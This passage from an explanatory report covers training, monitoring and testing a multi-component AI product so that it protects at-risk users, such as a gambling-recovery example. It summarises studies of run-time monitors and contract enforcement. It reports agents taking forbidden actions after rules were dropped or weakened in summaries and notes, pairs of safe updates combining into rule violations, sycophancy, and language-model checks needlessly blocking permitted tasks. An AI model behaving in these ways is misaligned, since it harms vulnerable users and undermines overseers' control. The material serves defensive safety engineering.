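To train such a reward for the memory store, the method would run the product up to that point and generate two candidate sets of memories. It would then run the remaining components several times with each set and average the final scores. The set with the higher average becomes the preferred example. Once trained on enough of these comparisons, the reward can score new memories without running the rest of the product.

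Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it against its own reward. Depending on the component, this can mean training a model's weights, rewriting a prompt, choosing a different model or changing a setting such as the number of pages to retrieve. Optimas keeps the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases. Because changing one component can make the others' rewards out of date, Optimas updates those rewards with new comparisons.

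The researchers tried this on five systems:

| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation | Accuracy | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | Accuracy | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| Biomedical retrieval | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.407 | 0.505 |
| Questions needing several documents | F1 score | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| Code generation | Tests passed | 36.7% | 38.9% |

Optimas reports an average improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative. But for recommendation and code, it calculates the improvement against a weaker alternative than the best one in its own results. Correcting this lowers the average to about 10.6%. The recommendation test had only 99 users, so the gain on that test amounts to three more correct predictions. Optimas was still the only method that improved all five systems.

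The learned rewards agreed with the final result in 78% of comparisons, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. GPT-4o did no better than chance when judging the same outputs. The learned rewards still ranked about one pair in five wrongly, which makes them an unreliable basis for a limit of 1 in 100, so the check on the whole system matters.

A local reward also copies any fault in the overall measure. The document task scored word overlap with a short correct answer, so one component's reward came to favour short outputs. A welfare score with a similar bias could teach the language model to leave out the total cost of a loan.

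Changing one component at a time has a further weakness, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The process can stop at a point where no single change helps, even though two changes together would. The at-risk flag is exactly such a case. Suppose sending the flag and obeying it each cost 0.1, and harm falls from 1 to 0 only if both happen:

| Memory store sends flag | Recommender obeys flag | Score |
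|---|---|---|
| No | No | −1.0 |
| Yes | No | −1.1 |
| No | Yes | −1.1 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.2 |

Either change alone makes the score worse than in the first row, so Optimas would reject both and leave the user unprotected. The team has to add the flag to both contracts first, then train the components to handle it better.

### Training for the welfare of a particular user

Neither SysDPO nor Optimas has been tested on user welfare. Their evaluations use measures such as image order, preferred answers and accuracy. Later research comes closer, but none of it trains a memory store, retriever, language model and recommender together.

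In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models together for safety. One answers the user, and the other suggests corrections and earns a reward equal to the improvement in the first model's score. Unsafe replies to a set of manipulative prompts fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and needless refusals on a separate test fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. This is good evidence that a component's own reward can track a shared result. But the study judged safety without considering who was asking, so a cheerful reply about betting odds would pass even if the user had a gambling problem.

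SafeCRS, the conversational recommender by Hao and colleagues, is the nearest published case to the rent-money constraint, because the same film can be fine for one user and a violation for another. The researchers took requests for films and games from Reddit and had a language model infer one sensitivity for each conversation, such as an aversion to gore. Each film has severity scores from 0 to 3 for sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes. Each sensitivity has a weight for each of those categories:

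```
graded risk  =  (w1·s1 + … + w5·s5) / ( 3 · (w1 + … + w5) )
final risk   =  the larger of graded risk and trigger (0 or 1)
```

For someone who avoids gore, violence has a weight of 1, frightening scenes 0.3 and the other categories zero. A film that scores 2 on both has a risk of (2 + 0.6) / (3 × 1.3), or 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.66, so it is unsafe for this user. If its frightening scenes scored 1, the risk would be 0.59 and the film would be safe. The trigger covers specific content that the five categories can miss. If viewers have tagged the film for excessive gore, its risk is 1 regardless of its category scores.

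Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from lists written by GPT-4o with the unsafe films removed. It learns to note which films it is rejecting and why, then list only the safe ones. In the second, it produces several lists per request and receives separate rewards for matching films that Reddit users recommended, avoiding unsafe films and giving exactly ten titles. The penalty for an unsafe film is twice as large in first place as in third. Because matches are rare, the method rescales each reward separately before adding them, so that the other two don't outweigh the reward for matching.

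These are the results for films, where "violations" is the share of the top five recommendations that were unsafe for the user, and "matches" is the share of Reddit's recommendations that appeared in the top ten:

| Model | Violations | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no safety training for this task | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first stage | 2.2% | 10.6% |
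| Llama-3.1-8B, both stages | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The headline reduction of 96.5% compares the last row with the first. Compared with the same model before training, the reduction is 94%, which is a fairer test. Recommendation quality was about a fifth lower than GPT-5.2's but well above the untrained model's. So most of the safety improvement came from the first stage, without reducing relevance.

At a rate of 1.2% per film, between 1.2% and 6.1% of five-film lists contain at least one violation, depending on how the violations cluster, so this is still not the same as meeting a limit of 1 in 100 sessions. The weight on the penalty for unsafe films is also fixed, unlike λ, so training doesn't adjust it to meet a chosen limit.

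SafeCRS trains one recommender using a sensitivity inferred for each user. If the inference is wrong, training rewards the model for protecting the user from the wrong thing. Human reviewers agreed with the inferred sensitivity in 93.3% of the cases they checked. But the researchers then added a sentence to the user's message stating the sensitivity outright, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please." The model therefore learned to respect a plain request, which is easier than noticing a hint or recalling a disclosure from months ago. An at-risk flag would give the recommender a similarly plain instruction. Each user in the study has only one sensitivity.

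*PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds memory to an assistant that gives advice about hazards in photographs. The assistant decides whether to consult stored facts about the people in the photograph before it responds. For example, someone who has collapsed may need different help if they have a particular medical condition. Training for hazards and personal memory together raised the share of answers that handled both properly from 12.9% to 28.6%. Training for only one left the model weak at the other.

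Their results also show the risk of relying on one combined score. A version trained only to imitate example answers scored slightly higher than the jointly trained version, at 30.0%, but gave dangerous advice in 18.8% of emergencies, compared with 8.7% for joint training. That difference was less clear when a second AI judge assessed the answers. Joint training also produced more false alarms on safe requests, and the researchers say they have not established that it reduces harm in cases that need both skills. The retriever stayed fixed throughout, so this study also trained only one component.

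For recommenders, *CALMRec* (2026) sets minimum levels for delayed satisfaction and negative feedback when choosing how much weight to give clicks and other signals. These minimums are similar in form to a user-welfare constraint, with satisfaction as a proxy for welfare.

### Components that another company owns

The company behind the rent-money product cannot change the parameters of the language model it rents, but it can change what goes into the model. Optimas likewise left GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku unchanged and adjusted their inputs. In the biomedical retrieval system, where Haiku scored the candidates, the whole gain came from new prompts and two numerical weights.

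Supplying the right information can matter more than training. In tests by Oh and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol handled both the hazard and the personal fact in 12.9% of cases when it had to choose whether to consult memory, and in 76.4% when the researchers gave it the retrieved memories. The conversation format also changed, so memory may not explain all of the difference. For the rented model, the equivalent would be to include the at-risk flag in every prompt instead of relying on the model to retrieve it.

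The memory store may belong to someone else too. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the store and its search untouched and changes how the language model uses the results. The model first lists different tasks in which each memory might come up and records what the memory could and could not justify. It then assigns the memory a role in the current request and checks its answer against that role. The researchers report better results on three benchmarks. They also found that accurate, relevant memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3% on cases drawn from tests of memory misuse.

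All these methods rely on adjusting the components the company controls. In the *x*·*y* example, suppose a supplier's memory store runs at *x* = 0.5. To keep harm within a limit of 0.1, the company can set its recommender to *y* = 0.2. If the supplier then releases an update that moves *x* to 1, harm doubles to 0.2 although the company has changed nothing. The company therefore needs notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version until it has retuned the recommender. It also needs run-time checks for the breaches that training doesn't prevent.

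## Enforcing the constraint while the system runs

Training leaves some breaches, so the product also needs a run-time monitor, a program that checks its behaviour as it happens and can block or change an action. The team could check the finished screen once, check the data at every hand-off between components, or keep a shared record of each user's protections for all components to consult. The costs differ:

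| Arrangement | Delay | Privacy | Needless restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | One check, plus a rewrite if it blocks the reply | One more program receives the at-risk flag | The user may lose a whole reply over one sentence |
| Each hand-off | Adds up with every check | Several checks may need the flag | Mistakes add up: four checks that each wrongly block 1% of sessions can block up to 4% |
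| Shared record | A short look-up | One list covers every flagged user | One wrong flag restricts the user everywhere |

Suppose that the user in the rent-money example has agreed to a flag.

### One check on the final screen

A check on the final screen covers everything the user is about to see, including content that no component has just produced, such as an old copy of an advertisement. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a check of this kind for AI agents. The check holds back the draft reply and judges it together with the steps that led to it, because checking after every step would make the product noticeably slower.

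On the Saturday afternoon, a final check that has the product list removes the betting app only if it also has the flag. The rent-money session is harder to handle. By the time the check runs, the language model may have turned the lender's page into general advice with no link or product name to match. The extraction step may also have saved "interested in short-term loans" from the draft, and blocking the reply does not delete that memory.

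In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap for private data by replaying 4,979 recorded runs in which AI agents worked together. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%. But private data still appeared in the agents' messages or shared memory in 68.8% of runs, the same as without the filter.

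### A check at each hand-off

When Li and colleagues also applied their privacy rule to every message and memory write, that 68.8% fell to 4.6%. Their strictest version removed all the information the final output was allowed to contain, while a more selective one kept all of it and exposed forbidden data in 1.7% of runs. Because these results come from a replay, they cannot show how the agents would have reacted to the missing information.

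Early checks also help because errors become harder to detect as components rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, put 346 wrong numbers into a chain of four agents that extracted company figures, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first step and 50.9% after the last.

In a separate test, a program compared the numbers with the correct ones. When this check ran after every hand-off, 16.2% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. The comparison overstates the benefit of checking early, because the check at the end could report an error but not correct it. A final check that can remove an advertisement would do better. A more useful finding is that the first hand-off matters most. The check there caught 75.4% of the errors,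 and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

The three checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of their 266 interventions was a mistake. Reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality with these checks, 4.44 with the end check and 4.16 with no check. The end check changed nothing, so its 0.28-point lead over no check may be chance, which would account for about half of its 0.51-point lead over the three checks.

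In the rent-money session, the most valuable hand-off check is between the retriever and the language model, where it can remove the lender's page while the page still carries its label. A check before each memory write, which Singh and Pawar also recommend, would stop the false interest in loans from reaching later sessions. On Saturday, a check between the recommender and the page shown to the user removes the betting app.

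Checks at hand-offs can still miss a harmful combination if each examines only the data passing through it. The stored memory "follows betting odds" is harmless by itself, and so is an empty promotion slot. Separate checks can also diverge over time because teams implement similar rules slightly differently, according to *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026). For example, one team might add fantasy football with cash prizes to its list of gambling products while another leaves it out.

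### A shared record of protections

With a shared record, the product stores the flag outside the conversation, and the language model and the recommender read it before they act. On Saturday, the recommender leaves out betting apps before ranking, so there is no gap to fill later. In the rent-money session, the language model reads the flag and the label on the lender's page, and does not use the page.

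The alternative, passing the protection along in ordinary text, is unreliable. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was visible. After a language model had summarised the conversation to save space, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a check of five of the models, none broke a rule that remained in the summary, but they broke 38% of those that the summary had dropped.

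Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. An at-risk flag resembles an organisation-specific rule, because nothing in a model's general training indicates that this particular user should not see a betting app. Chen put the exact rule back after every summary, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The summaries in these tests were deliberately short, and longer ones kept more of the rules.

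A rule can also lose its force while remaining in the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document lacks approval for sharing. The next agent's note describes the approval as a formality, so a third agent tries to send the document. In one test, agents that received such weakened notes chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full record reduced the rate to zero. The high rate is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers had told the agents not to let mere caveats stop them.

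Telling the agents to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes remained defective. Checking only the final action would therefore miss a damaged record that could mislead the next component. The full record contained a stop instruction, the condition for lifting it, the person who could lift it and a safe alternative. For the rent-money user, the instruction might be "no gambling or high-cost credit promotions", the condition might be the expiry date, the person might be the user, and the alternative might be "show an unlisted product or nothing".

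British gambling companies already share a record of this kind. The Gambling Commission's *An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge* (2021) explains that online gamblers hold three accounts on average, so no single company can see all of a customer's gambling. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examined the plan in a 2023 report. According to Payment Expert (2026), the resulting system, GamProtect, holds an identifier and a flag showing that an account was closed, and participating companies close the accounts of matching customers.

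GamProtect also shows how enforcement can reduce privacy. Matching continues for at least five years and can last for 35, after which the records are archived for seven. Racing Post's *Privacy watchdog backs plans allowing financial data to be shared* reports that gamblers feared more restrictions and closures, and that the government considered a wider customer database unjustified on privacy grounds. The invented product's flag is much milder because it expires after two years and only withholds promotions.

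A component can read the flag in the shared record and ignore it, so the product also needs checks at a few important points, such as before memory writes and before the screen appears. Li and colleagues likewise recommend strict checks for actions that could break an important rule and lighter ones elsewhere. They would also reject an action based on an out-of-date version of the record, which would protect a user who had just switched on a limit.

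### ContrAgent: rules about the order of events

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, enforces assume-guarantee contracts while an AI agent runs. It treats a session as a sequence of tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as "issue a refund". For each call, ordinary code tests simple facts, such as which tool the agent called, the refund amount or the number of earlier calls. Temporal logic operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" combine these facts into rules about order.

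One rule for the invented product is that whenever the memory store retrieves an at-risk flag, ranking must not begin until the recommender has received it. In temporal logic:

```
flag = the memory store retrieves an at-risk flag
recv = the recommender receives the flag
rank = the recommender begins ranking

G( flag → ( (¬rank U recv) ∨ G ¬rank ) )
```

G means "always", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". The last part covers sessions in which the recommender never ranks anything. To use ContrAgent here, the company would have to make all three events visible to the monitor, for example by having one agent carry them out through tool calls.

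After each event, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- **Idle:** the assumption has failed for good, so the contract requires nothing.
- **Fail:** the assumption has not failed for good, but the guarantee has.
- **Active:** neither has failed for good. A required action may still be outstanding.

Suppose the contract assumes that the memory store never returns an error. On Saturday, the verdicts might be:

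| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The memory store retrieves the flag | Active |
| The recommender tries to begin ranking | Fail, so the monitor blocks the attempt |
| The recommender receives the flag | Active |
| The recommender begins ranking | Active |

If the memory store returns an error instead, the verdict is idle. Treating this as permission to continue would be dangerous, because the user might have a flag that the store failed to retrieve. A sensible default for the product would be to show no promotions until the look-up works. When it runs live, ContrAgent also rejects events that break an assumption.

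A verdict can be active even when the user is not safe, because the contract stays active if the product missed the user's disclosure and the betting app appears. The rule also ensures only that the recommender receives the flag, so a second rule has to forbid listed products once the flag arrives.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields with written procedures. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out:

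| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The safeguards that rely on language models prevented most forbidden actions but also blocked many permitted ones. With a weaker model as the agent, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt. With ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98%, but the success rate fell to 68%.

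The contracts came from the same written procedures that the test used for scoring, so these results show how well ContrAgent enforces known rules, but not whether a team would think of the right rules for user welfare. The contracts caught only about 75% of recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, mainly because they did not cover the violations in the rest.

A count of broken rules is also a poor measure of harm. On another set of tasks, τ²-bench, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against combining a message to the user with a tool call. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts with no violations rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field. For the rent-money product, the team should count a late log entry separately from a betting ad.

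Rules of this kind need facts that are clearly true or false at a particular moment. Ranking either has or has not begun, but no single event marks when a friendly tone becomes pressure. Gradual influence is even harder to capture in a rule, because 40 conversations may each be acceptable but together make betting seem normal. A counter could limit how often the assistant mentions gambling, but it would treat warnings and encouragement alike. The monitor could use a language model to judge tone, but it would then lose the consistent verdicts that make ContrAgent useful. Xiao and colleagues accept that harms in free-form text need a separate check.

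### Monitoring combinations as components change

Contracts cover combinations that the team already knows about. Zhang and colleagues, who found the 43 failures between pairs of agent updates, also built a monitor that looks for new combinations as components change. In their example, one update adds Bob to an authorised group and another lets that group use a bank account. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

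The monitor stores such combinations in a hypergraph. Each node is one version of a memory, instruction, tool or other item in a component. A hyperedge joins all the nodes in one possible interaction. An ordinary graph joins nodes only in pairs, so it cannot directly represent a danger that arises only when three are combined. For the rent-money product, a hyperedge might join "follows betting odds", an instruction to rank items by interest, and a promotion slot.

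Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With three components and *n* items in each, the number of combinations across components is:

```
3n² + n³        n = 100:   30,000 + 1,000,000  =  1,030,000
```

One more item in any component would add 10,200 combinations, so when a component changes, the monitor checks only the part of the hypergraph near the change. It proposes new combinations based on earlier ones, and a small language model discards any that are implausible. If a designer added a promotion slot to the weekend suggestions page, the monitor might propose combining it with the betting interest and the ranking instruction.

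During a session, the monitor marks each node as it comes into use. When every node in a hyperedge is active for the same action, a safety checker examines that action before it takes effect. The betting interest alone triggers no check. These are the results on three sets of tasks, counting only cases in which each update was safe and useful by itself:

| Tasks | Failures, no monitor | Failures, with monitor | Actions checked | Added time per task |
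|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 | 2 of 157 (1.27%) | 33.6% | 32.5 s |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 20.1% | 28.1 s |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 of 1,243 (0.08%) | 24.6% | 19.8 s |

Checking every action left one failure instead of three but added 80 to 140 seconds per task. Even 20 seconds is too long for most chat replies, so the invented product would need a much faster checker or have to load promotions after the reply. The Agent-SafetyBench result is weak evidence because only two cases failed without the monitor. A monitor that randomly missed one failure in five would still have a 64% chance of catching both.

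Looking further from each change raised the share of actions checked to 47.6% but did not remove the last two AgentDojo failures. Checking every action also left a failure, so the safety checker may be partly responsible. It applied the same safety criterion that was used to score each benchmark's results. No equally reliable criterion exists for user welfare, so a real product would probably miss more failures.

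The monitor also misses some combinations. It links only items from different components, so two memories that together mislead the model would not trigger a check. It also tracks each action separately, so it would not connect a loan offer in March with a betting ad in June. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often agents completed these tasks without any monitor, so it is unclear how much useful work the monitor prevents.

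### Responding to a breach

ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or refer it to a person. When it rejects a call, it also sends the agent the reason and instructions on what to do next. In the rent-money product, the right response depends on what the monitor has found.

Omitting an advertisement is usually enough, because the user loses nothing they asked for, but omitting part of a reply can make it incomplete. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the checks removed a wrong number but the next agent failed to use the correct one in 87 of 266 cases. If the monitor removes the lender's page, it should therefore request another page from the retriever, such as one on emergency rent support. Otherwise the user may get a sympathetic reply with no practical help.

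Asking the user makes sense when their wishes are unclear, for instance when a flagged user asks about "football offers" and might mean match tickets. The question should be about the tickets, because "Do you want to see betting offers?" would itself promote gambling. It should also not mention the flag, since someone else may be looking at the screen.

Human help is the most expensive response, and reviewers miss things. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), human review removed all six identity errors but only 54.5% of 244 new unsupported claims. A reviewer would probably notice a betting ad more reliably than a subtly one-sided description of a loan. If a user says they are about to gamble their rent money, the product could offer a gambling helpline without waiting for a reviewer. The user should be free to decline, and the company should not contact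 anyone else based only on a flag.

### When safeguards conflict

Two safeguards can each work correctly and still interfere with each other. Software engineers call this feature interaction, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2003 review of it by Calder and colleagues. In a standard example from telephones, call waiting alerts someone to a second call during a conversation, while call forwarding sends calls elsewhere when the line is busy. If a second call arrives, both features apply, but they require different actions.

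The rent-money product could have similar conflicts. A filter that removes every page about gambling would also remove the helpline that another safeguard is meant to show. Conflicts can also involve timing. Suppose a second rule keeps the page fast by requiring ranking to begin on the next step after the memory store responds. For a flagged user, the first rule requires the recommender to receive the flag before ranking begins, so the product cannot obey both.

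Before the product runs, ContrAgent can test whether all the contracts can apply and be satisfied together. If they can't, it finds the smallest groups of rules that conflict. But this test could miss the timing conflict, because a session without a flag satisfies both rules. The team should repeat the test with the added condition that the memory store retrieves a flag, and do the same for every other condition that triggers a safeguard.

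When the team finds a conflict, someone has to decide which rule takes priority. Li and colleagues propose storing a priority, a scope and an expiry date with each rule, and recording which rule allowed each action. The rewritten constraint already settles the timing conflict, since no component's rule can override the user's protection. If the flag arrives late, the page can load on time with an empty promotion slot. For the helpline, the team can add an exception for support services to the gambling filter, then rerun the conflict test in case this creates a new problem.

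## Testing the assembled system and monitoring it after release

A team can check on paper that its contracts fit together, but it has to run the assembled product to learn how often the components still breach the constraint. Before release, controlled tests can show which combination of components causes a breach. After release, the team has to look for breaches that the tests missed and find out whether users are coming to harm.

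### Running changes separately and then together

Suppose the team wants to make two changes to the rent-money product: letting the memory store keep interests such as "follows betting odds", and turning on the recommender. To find out whether the changes interact, it runs the same at-risk users' messages through four versions. The results here are invented:

| Version | Interests stored | Recommender on | Breaches per 1,000 sessions |
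|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 1 |
| Memory change alone | Yes | No | 1 |
| Recommender alone | No | Yes | 3 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 21 |

Each change looks nearly harmless alone. If their effects simply added up, the last version would have three breaches. The other 18 come from the interaction:

```
interaction  =  both − memory alone − recommender alone + baseline
             =  21 − 1 − 3 + 1  =  18
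```

The team needs many sessions per version because learned components don't behave the same way every time. Suppose every version breached the constraint in 5% of sessions for some unrelated reason. With one session per version, 1 in 20 of the tests that passed the first three runs would fail the last by chance, and the team would mistake those failures for an interaction.

Everything else in the comparison has to stay the same, which can be difficult. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots. After the first session, when the chatbots had no earlier session to remember, people assigned to one with memory were less willing to take its advice than people assigned to one without. The researchers suggest that this may be due to the instructions on how to personalise, which the version without memory lacked. For a fair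 comparison, the baseline version of the rent-money product should keep its memory instructions and receive an empty list of memories.

### How often safe updates fail together

Zhang and colleagues used this four-run design to find their 43 interaction failures. Their AI agents all ran on one language model, Qwen3-32B. The updates to the agents' memory, prompts, skills and tools came from existing methods for learning from experience, and no attacker was involved.

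A pair of updates qualified only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful for the task. The researchers chose the pairs before seeing any joint results. When the joint run broke a safety rule, they read the record of the agent's actions to confirm that the two updates together had caused the violation. This gives some protection against chance results.

| Tasks | Combinations run | Qualified | Failed together | Failure rate |
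|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

They then tested sets of three updates, which takes eight runs per set. A set qualified only if all seven combinations with fewer than three updates, including the original agent, were acceptable. With all three updates active, 15 of 138 qualifying sets failed on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench. Testing only single updates and pairs would have missed all 18 failures.

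The failure rates differ so much partly because the tasks differ. All 600 AgentDojo combinations come from 60 variants of one refund calculation and ten pairs of updates, so a few pairs could account for many of the 22 failures. Agent Security Bench covers 47 tasks in ten fields, including law and medicine. The 18.18% figure comes from two failures in 11 cases and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed products.

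The experiment shows that updates can pass careful separate tests and still fail together, but it offers much less evidence about user welfare. The violations involved tool use that is easy to see in a log, such as an agent using a grade-management tool when nobody had asked it to. None of the three benchmarks measures whether a person ended up worse off.

### Choosing which combinations to test

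Even three components with ten possible states each have 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of states from different components, or 1,300 combinations. Testing each combination in 299 sessions, the minimum for a limit of 1%, would take 388,700 sessions.

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number of combinations. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, it uses a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three if the team can afford it. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for three on/off components:

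| Test | Memory | Retriever | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

Another set of four, made up of the version with everything off and the three versions with exactly one component off, also covers every pair, but it never runs the complete product, so the team should choose the set above. If the first test fails, the team still has to run the missing versions to find out which components are responsible.

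If the memory, retriever and recommender each have ten states, 100 tests can cover all 300 pairs of states from different components. The team numbers each component's states from 0 to 9, tests every memory state with every retriever state, and sets the recommender to the last digit of their sum. But these tests cover only 100 of the 1,000 possible three-way combinations.

The method assumes that a few factors are enough to cause most failures. That looks doubtful here, because on AgentDojo the failure rate for qualifying triples (10.87%) was not far below the rate for pairs. So the team should start by testing the minimal unsafe sets from its map, whatever their size, and use a covering array for combinations that nobody has thought of. For the rent-money product, the team would first test the combination of the betting interest, a promotion slot and a missing flag.

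The array's coverage also depends on how the team defines its factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. Covering every pair of factor values guarantees a test of an old disclosure alongside a new betting interest if the age of the disclosure and the betting interest are separate factors, but not if "memory state" is one factor with ten versions of the whole store. *M³-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, because earlier research on neural networks found that higher coverage does not always find more defects.

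### How many sessions are enough

If the true breach rate were exactly at the limit of 1%, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent sessions would be 0.99^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be at most 5%:

```
0.99^n  ≤  0.05
n  ≥  ln 0.05 / ln 0.99  ≈  298.1
```

A plan that allows no breaches needs 299 sessions, one that allows a single breach needs 473, and one that allows two needs 628. The team has to choose the plan before testing starts, because adding sessions after each failure gives the product extra chances to pass by luck.

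A product that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 clean sessions is only 22%. A team that expects a rate close to the limit should plan for a much larger test.

All 299 sessions must come from at-risk users. They account for 2% of the invented product's sessions, so a random sample of 299 would include about six of theirs. Six sessions without a breach are compatible with a breach rate as high as 39%. To get 299 at-risk sessions by random sampling, the team would need about 15,000 sessions, so creating at-risk test accounts is easier.

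The sessions must also be independent. If ten accounts supply 30 sessions each and one account has a damaged memory store, all 30 of its sessions may go wrong. The team can avoid this by running 299 accounts and judging one randomly chosen session from each. The limit on repeated breaches applies to people rather than sessions. If 59 accounts each run for 90 days and none has two or more breaches, that supports a rate of repeated breaches below 1 in 20 people.

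These calculations apply only if the test sessions resemble ordinary use. Sessions designed around dangerous combinations will probably produce more breaches than usual, so the team should use them to find faults and leave them out of the estimate.

### A test for the rent-money product

With the language model always running, the team can switch memory, retrieval and recommendation on and off in all eight arrangements. Repeating the four versions in the first table with retrieval on might give the second row here:

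| Breaches per 1,000 sessions | Neither | Memory | Recommender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval off | 1 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Retrieval on | 4 | 5 | 6 | 27 |

With retrieval on, the interaction between memory and the recommender is 27 − 5 − 6 + 4, or 20, compared with 18 before. Chance could easily produce a difference of two. The retriever causes a few breaches by itself, but most come from memory and the recommender together, so the team should investigate that combination first. Running the complete product with and without its run-time monitor would also show how many breaches the monitor prevents.

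The test accounts should represent varied users. One might say outright that they are recovering from problem gambling, while another says only "I can't go near the bookies again". A third dismisses the question about protection without answering, and a fourth has a flag that expired last week. The accounts should also include a novelist whose hero gambles and someone who enjoys a bet they can afford, to check for needless restrictions. Some at-risk users should write in a regional dialect, to check whether the safeguards all fail on the same phrases.

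Each account then runs 30 sessions over a simulated 90 days, with its memories and taps carrying over from one session to the next. The disclosure comes in session 2, the rent question in session 15 and the request for something to do on Saturday in session 20. The other sessions are about recipes, travel and work. The components' clocks have to follow the simulated dates, because flags expire and the store treats old facts differently from new ones.

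To test whether accumulated data causes a breach, the team can copy the account, reset the copy's memories and click history to their state after session 2, and repeat the Saturday session. If the long-running account gets the betting app more often than the reset copy, data accumulated between sessions 2 and 20 is responsible.

### Simulated users and model judges

Thousands of sessions are too many for people to act out, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic these simulated users are. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent.

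The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more of the details at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people's behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial of a prompt based on these findings and meant to make it more human.

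These differences would make the rent-money product look safer than it is. A simulated user who explains their gambling problem in full is easier to recognise than a person who hints at it. A polite simulated user is also more likely to accept a correction, and in the MIST experiments memory-induced sycophancy fell sharply when users admitted their mistake. The recommender's loop is even harder to simulate, because it depends on the user's taps, and a language model playing the user has no urge to bet. The team could set the tapping rate by hand and test several values, including high ones.

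*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants. The two positions are partly compatible. A simulator that makes every version look ten points better would still rank the versions correctly, but it would be useless for deciding whether a breach rate is below 1%. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

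Model judges rated how a conversation felt too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, although it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also predicted people's judgments poorly. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

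A customer may leave happy without knowing that the refund went to the wrong account, so human judgment is not always more reliable than the log. For the rent-money product, testers can check the log to see whether a betting ad appeared, but human reviewers should judge whether a reply steered the user.

The study's participants were also playing a role, in English and mostly in ordinary customer-service situations, so people in real financial trouble may differ from simulators even more than these participants did. Testing the product on people in recovery could expose them to the harm the test is meant to detect. Asking them to write realistic messages and review the results would be safer.

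### Faults that component checks miss

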